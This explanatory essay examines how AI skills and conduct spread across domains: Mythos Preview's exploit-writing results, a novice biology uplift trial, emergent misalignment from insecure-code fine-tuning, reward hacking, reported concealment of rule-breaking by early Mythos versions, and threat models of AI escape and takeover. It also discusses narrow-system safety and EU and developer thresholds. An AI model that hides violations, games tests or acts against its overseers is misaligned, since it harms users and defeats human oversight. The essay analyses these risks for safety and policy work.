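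An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The larger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws.

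The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its main test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between 3 and 6. But the later version was also the first model to complete an attack on a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

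These networks are easier targets than most real ones because the model starts with access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A model's ability to complete a long attack can also rise quickly without any new security skill, because small gains on each step compound over a long task. If all 32 steps had to succeed and their outcomes were independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would raise the share of completed attempts from about 30 to 60 per cent. In real attempts, a failed step need not end the attack because the model can retry it, but small gains in general reliability could still turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

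### Whether the leap was overstated

Some critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

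*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lead on a benchmark that outside researchers built from 41 repaired flaws in a browser component. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

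The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

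### How far the skill had to transfer

The leap was therefore real, at least in writing exploits, but it is harder to establish whether it came from general training. Anthropic describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, so outsiders cannot check how much of it concerned security. The company's statement could be true even if the model had read thousands of articles about hacking in pretraining, or had practised on programming tasks that involve finding the causes of crashes. A proper test would compare Mythos Preview with an otherwise identical model trained without such material, and Anthropic has not published one.

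One result does fit the company's account. Mythos Preview was also above the previous trend on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capability index, although the size of the gap depended heavily on the method. Extra security training alone would probably not have improved the model so broadly.

But even if Anthropic is right, the skill may not have transferred far. In the company's tests, the model read a program's code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and added debugging code where necessary. Programmers do much the same to fix an ordinary bug. AISI calls software engineering "a skillset related to cyber, but broader". Before Mythos Preview, it estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months. The similar rates suggest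 that the two skills are improving together, though the rates could also be similar if developers were working on both.

So the theory of identical elements can explain Mythos Preview without assuming a general faculty of reasoning. Most of the methods come from programming, and better autonomy lets the model apply them over more steps. Developers still face a risk, because a model trained to program very well may also become a capable attacker. Filtering kept hazardous biology out of O'Brien's models, but it mostly removed facts. It would probably be harder to remove the skill of exploiting flaws without also damaging the skill of repairing them.

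### From biology benchmarks to the laboratory

Good test scores do not always lead to practical ability. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76).

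Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Some participants had language models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the participants with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of those without (6.6 per cent).

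The risk ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished the whole sequence, so the trial could not measure the models' effect on it precisely.

Results on the separate tasks suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More people in the group with models also reached the stage in question for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had not planned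 this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Participants seem to have faced several obstacles. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they lacked knowledge needed for a harder task and often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants also had to ask the right questions and carry out the advice by hand, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource. The trial therefore measured how well people could use a model rather than what the model could do itself.

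In software, the model can do the work itself, without a person carrying out the steps. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote from the developer, not a trial, but it shows why results from one field are a poor guide to the other. A program either runs or fails, so a model can check its own attempts thousands of times. The models in the laboratory trial also date from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what novices could do with the strongest 2026 systems.

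### Flawed code and harmful advice

Conduct can spread much further from the original training than these skills did. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident. They first reported it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. They called it emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour contrary to what the developer intended.

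Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report, says that the trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It told a user who was tired of her husband to consider having him killed, and at other times said that AI should enslave humans. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* puts the rate of harmful answers at 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

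*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls that help to isolate the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so extra training on programming was not enough. Training on insecure code presented as educational did not produce it either, so flawed code alone cannot explain the result. The effect seems to depend on the model giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it, which looks like what a person who means harm would do.

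Other researchers have since produced the effect with wrong advice in many subjects, including medicine. They usually measured it with a few dozen questions or fewer, which makes their rates hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the subject a model had been trained on. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies hardly changed.

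Their main measure is the rise in misconduct as a share of the largest rise possible:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift for each model over all 13 datasets. It also gives the change in the share of coherent answers and in general ability, measured by tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

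| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in ability, in points | Change in coherent answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

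The highest figure may be partly due to lost ability, because a model that knows less gives more false answers. The lowest figure, for Qwen3.8-27B, may not mean that the model is resistant. The team trained small sets of added parameters, which reached fewer parts of this model because of its unusual design.

Pulzo reports that Betley has suggested bad conduct spreads further in stronger models because they generalise better. The higher rate for GPT-4.1 fits this idea, but the open models show no clear trend with size, and the two newest changed least. Training on insecure code also had less effect than in the original experiment. On average across the eight models, it produced no harmful answers to the eight questions Betley's team had used, although discrimination rose on the larger test. The eight models did not include GPT-4o or the open model most affected in the original study, and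 each had only one training run per dataset.

### Personas and other explanations

The best-known explanation is that the model takes on a different persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how models learn from their training text to imitate many types of people, some helpful and others careless or misleading. A careless or malicious person would write insecure code, so training a model on such code makes the model more likely to act like one in every conversation.

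In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. They found that a feature for a misaligned persona controls emergent misalignment. They also showed that the effect can arise from reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on imitating bad answers. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features had become weaker in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening some of these made the models behave well again. Fewer of them could make a normal model misbehave when weakened, so the loss of a helpful persona is probably only part of the cause.

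A single bad persona is too simple an explanation for how misconduct spreads. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that gave harmful answers to Betley's questions at identical rates. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one kind of misconduct differed by more than 0.2 on their scale. Different training material may bring out different personas, or the change may not involve a persona at all. Some researchers think the model infers an intention from the examples. Others argue that misbehaving in general is easier to learn than misbehaving on one task. Each group has tested its explanation on different models and data, so nobody has yet compared the explanations fairly.

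The effect may also be less stable than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on answer length in the two sets of examples. When the lengths were equal, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad conduct. The paper concludes that some of the reported misconduct may come from superficial features of the training data.

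Domingues and colleagues cite countermeasures that limit how far training can change a model, which reduce the misconduct but do not remove it. More worryingly, they also cite evidence that some methods only hid the problem. The treated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a cue that resembled their earlier training.

### Cheating that spreads

Outside research, people rarely train models on bad answers deliberately, but models can learn to cheat without anyone intending it. If the automatic check used in RLVR has a weakness, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes.

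Domingues and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reward hacking led to wider misconduct. Taylor and colleagues produced the effect by training on harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in the kind of reinforcement learning developers use to build real products. The second result matters more in practice, because companies rely on automatic checks for mathematics and programming, and no check is perfect. The persona explanation would apply here too, since a model that earns rewards by deceiving the checker is repeatedly acting as a cheat would.

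Deployed and internal systems have shown related behaviour, but its cause is less certain. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions during internal testing. One version found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. The company found no clear cases in the final version. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Neither account shows that rewarding cheating during training caused the behaviour.

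### Shared methods and shared dispositions

Skills seem to transfer between tasks that share methods. A programmer's way of tracking down a bug is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't help with choosing the right genetic material. Conduct may spread even between tasks with no facts or techniques in common, as long as the same disposition could lead to both. A malicious person, for example, might write insecure code and also advise someone to murder their spouse.

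The control with educational code supports this distinction. Both versions contained insecure code and could teach a model how to write flaws, but only the version without a stated purpose led to harmful answers outside coding. The apparent motive therefore affected how far the conduct spread.

Changing a model's conduct also seems to take less training than teaching it a new skill. Pretraining had already taught GPT-4o what a hired killer is, so fine-tuning on 6,000 programming examples only had to change which of its existing ways of answering the model used. Similarly, RLVR often makes a model use abilities it already has, while teaching it an unfamiliar subject usually takes far more data. A small amount of bad training could therefore change a model's conduct in many domains without making it more skilled in any of them.

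Developers therefore need different tests for dangerous skills and for conduct. They can look for dangerous skills mainly in fields that share methods with the training, such as security after training on programming. But they have to test conduct in subjects that appear unrelated to the training, because good conduct in the trained subject and related ones is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

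The two risks also add to each other. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but says it probably also poses the greatest risk from misalignment. The company compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A model that very rarely misbehaves can still do serious harm if people trust it with difficult work and seldom check what it does.

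## Whether narrow systems are safer than general ones

Skills and behavior can spread between domains when one model does many jobs, so it seems a sensible precaution to build narrow systems, each competent in only one or a few domains. How much this helps depends on the harm. Someone planning a chemical attack may need help with only one difficult step, but a system that escaped its developer's control would have to do many different things well.

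### Serious harm from one skill

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) showed that a narrow system can be dangerous. Their model proposed molecules for new medicines but could not hold a conversation or write software. It normally penalized predicted toxicity, and the researchers changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents that were not in its training data.

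One reply is that designing a toxic molecule is only one step toward a weapon. The toxicity scores were only predictions, and the team did not make any of the molecules. An attacker would also have to obtain controlled ingredients, make the substance safely and find a way to use it. Hong's laboratory trial supports this reply, since few novices completed the core tasks with or without a language model. But the reply applies mainly to novices, because a trained chemist already has the practical skills and may lack only the design that the model provides.

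Biological design models, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures, raise the same problem. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Specialists had to build and test the designs, and a small minority worked. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) focuses on abilities that could serve both beneficial and harmful research.

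Narrowness therefore does not prevent misuse. The danger depends on whether the system's one skill is the one an attacker lacks.

### Loss of control takes several skills

A system acting against its developers would need a wider range of skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system might plan and acquire resources, gain influence through manipulation, bribery or hacking, and eventually take power from people. This would require long-range planning, deception, persuasion and technical skill, and the system would have to adapt as people responded. Bengio and colleagues argue that a chess program, or a system that detects cancer in scans, is unlikely to have the general knowledge to do this, even if it far surpasses people at its own task.

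A simple calculation shows why it matters whether these skills develop together. Suppose an escape requires five skills, and a future model has a probability of 0.6 of having each one at the necessary level. These numbers are only illustrative. If the skills are independent, then:

chance of having all five = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of having each of five necessary skills. It lacks at least one of them 92 per cent of the time if the skills are independent, and 40 per cent of the time if it always has either all five or none.

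Real skills probably fall between these extremes. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among benchmark scores. If the five skills followed bell curves and each pair had a correlation of 0.73, the chance of having all five would be about 0.35. That correlation describes differences between existing models on ordinary tests, so it may not apply to deception or hacking.

Uneven abilities in an AI system are less reassuring if its skills are correlated. Some people find them reassuring because one weak skill could stop a dangerous plan. But with correlated skills, a model that has four of the five skills a plan needs is more likely to have the fifth. The skills may also all reach a dangerous level at about the same time, leaving little warning.

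However, correlated skills can still be at very different levels. Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of having each of four skills but only a 0.1 probability of having the fifth. The chance of having all five cannot exceed 0.1, however closely the skills are correlated. A persistent weakness can therefore offer protection if the model can't work around it. A model that is poor at operating a computer through its screen might use a programming interface instead, or persuade a person to help. METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind programming also suggests that some weaknesses only delay the risk.

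Narrow skills also limit the harm a system can do if it behaves badly. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior in many domains, but a system with few skills would have fewer ways to act on that change.

### Services instead of a single general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes providing general AI abilities through many separate services. Each would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some would develop new services. People could then have the full range of AI abilities without building a single system that has all of them and pursues its own goals.

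Drexler uses translation as an example. Knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry can improve a translation, but a system optimised for quality and efficiency would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. He therefore proposes limiting a system's task rather than its knowledge. This distinction matters because broad training data can make a system better at a narrow job.

Drexler acknowledges that people could use the services in his model to build dangerous agents or to do harm directly. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees no sharp line between agents and other systems.

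### Limits on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to combining autonomy (the ability to act without close supervision), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks) in one system. The more of these properties a system has to a high degree, the more strictly he would regulate it.

| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
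|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | No requirements | No requirements |
| One property | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two properties | MuZero, which learns to play many games | Registration with the government | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None in early 2025 | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and an off switch nobody can remove |

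A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aguirre also proposes a ban, until countries agree otherwise, on models that use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) in training or run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties liable for harm even if nobody proved that they were at fault. Developers could avoid this stricter rule by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or otherwise safe. Aguirre recognises that narrowness is not always enough, and suggests that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is both narrow and passive.

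Some systems may already have all three properties. Mythos Preview, a general model that can exploit software flaws without supervision, arguably belongs in the last row. If so, the proposal would require governments to restrict existing products as well as prevent future ones.

### A broad system without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a general system without goals, which they call "Scientist AI". It has two parts. One generates possible explanations of the evidence and weighs them by fit and simplicity. The other uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Neither is supposed to prefer one outcome in the world to another or keep goals between questions.

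The argument for the Scientist AI is that dangerous agency requires ways to act, goals and intelligence, so removing any one of them should prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow system limits intelligence, whereas the Scientist AI has no goals and can only give probabilities.

The Scientist AI could also act as a safeguard for other systems. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete some files, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3 per cent chance of serious harm. If the operator's limit is 1 per cent, the safeguard blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues say the safeguard would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so this plan depends on building a very capable system that has no goals.

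A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Someone could ask it to help design a weapon. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy to block harmful questions and answers, but they acknowledge that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements. Their paper describes a research plan, so it does not test whether the finished system would be safe.

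### Whether the limits would hold

Companies have strong commercial reasons to build general systems, since they can sell one model for many jobs and customers often want help with work that crosses domains. OpenAI's general model o3 also beat the specialised o1-ioi at competitive programming without using a contest-specific procedure. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and countries rewards systems that can act with less supervision.

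Narrow systems can be excellent and need little computation when the task is well defined. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used only about one hundred-thousandth as much training computation as GPT-4. But he also points out that driving, which seems narrow, requires a lot of knowledge about the world to do reliably. Strictly limiting breadth might therefore make some systems less safe at their own tasks.

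Drexler responds to the criticism that many separate systems could cost too much to develop by arguing that developers already build large systems from specialised components, such as vision and planning in a self-driving car. Developers have since built many products around general language models connected to tools, so the services model describes only part of what happened. A later essay, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies the services model to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

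Combining systems also creates a safety problem. If five narrow systems each have one of the five skills needed for a dangerous plan, a person can connect them to get all five. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents with complementary skills might also cooperate against people if this helped them reach their goals. Drexler thinks people could easily disrupt such collusion under suitable conditions. Neither argument settles how systems would behave in practice, but a regulator who assesses each system separately could miss what they can do together.

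Transfer might also widen a narrow system's abilities, depending on the domain. O'Brien's filtered models did not regain hazardous biological knowledge through general ability, and most single-domain training in Wu's experiment barely changed performance elsewhere. A protein model is therefore unlikely to become good at persuasion by accident. Programming and hacking share many more methods than protein modeling and persuasion do, so a programming system would be harder to keep narrow.

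Bengio and colleagues argue that developers build general systems partly because learning in many domains lets systems reason by analogy between them. The evidence on post-training gives this only limited support, but broad pretraining does seem to supply many of the skills that later training brings out. A useful specialised system may therefore need a broad base model, and more training could bring out some of the base model's other skills. Aguirre makes the related point that pushing one of his three properties very far tends to increase the others.

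### Whether skill in AI research is enough

A system that was good only at AI research might not need transfer to gain other skills, because it could design and train a successor that had them. For example, a system with little knowledge of persuasion might still be able to collect suitable data, write a training program and test whether the new model was persuasive.

The process could also speed up. Once a company has a system as good as its best researchers, it can run many copies on the computers it uses for training. The copies might then help build a better system, which does the next round of research faster. Bengio and colleagues warn that people might eventually no longer be needed, leaving little time between moderately dangerous systems and much more dangerous ones.

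Drexler agrees that automating research could greatly accelerate AI progress, but he does not think it requires a self-modifying agent. Separate systems could each do part of the research while people decide which products to develop and release. On this view, a system skilled at research becomes dangerous when people also give it the freedom to choose what to build and the computers to build it.

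AI systems are doing a growing share of research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. In a September post, the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it.

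Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the research, because someone has to choose the questions and judge the results. If the 26 per cent measures working time, cutting that time to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would make research only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The rapid growth in Claude's share is therefore more significant than its effect so far, but that growth covers only six months.

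OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This suggests that the agents' research judgement lagged behind their programming skill, though two cases are too few to estimate how often such systems fail, and newer models may do better.

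All these systems are based on general models, so their success does not show that a narrow system could do the same research. AI research combines programming, mathematics, experimental design and writing. But a system could help build a successor with expertise in biology or politics without having that expertise itself. Controls on research systems therefore have to cover the models they train and the computers they can use, as well as their own skills.

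### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. The definition, quoted in a European Commission consultation paper (2025), requires "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it sets no minimum number of tasks.

The Commission therefore uses training computation as a guide. Under its *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly this much computation. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, shows that an earlier draft suggested a threshold one-tenth as high.

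The threshold has exceptions. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model above 10²³ FLOP that is good only at transcribing speech would not count as general-purpose. A model below the threshold can count if it is competent at many tasks.

The Act has a second threshold for the most advanced models. If a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it has systemic risk, meaning that it could have large effects across the EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risks, although it can argue that the model does not belong in this category. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category.

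These rules can miss dangerous narrow systems. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A specialised biological model could therefore fall outside the category even if its one skill were extremely dangerous. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the first threshold. AlphaFold is not known to be dangerous in this way, but it shows how little computation a powerful narrow system may need. Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses of AI, but the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.

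Computation is also a poor measure of the effects of later training. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Emergent misalignment took just 6,000 training examples, which require far less computation than that. The high threshold spares small developers from heavy obligations, but a small modification can affect a model much more than its computation suggests.

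### Developers' thresholds for separate skills

AI companies' safety rules usually set thresholds for particular dangerous skills. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. A model that reaches that level in any one area triggers extra safeguards, whatever its scores in the others.

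This approach can detect a dangerous skill in a small or narrow model, which a computation threshold may miss. But it covers only the companies that adopt such rules and the skills they choose to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked areas in 2025 and put long-range autonomy on a secondary list for further research. Both are among the skills a system might need to escape human control.

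Separate thresholds for each capability can also miss dangerous combinations. A model might fall just below the limits for hacking and AI research but be good enough at planning and persuasion to use both effectively. Developers could test for this with long tasks that require several of these skills together, including some where people block the model's first plan and it has to recover.
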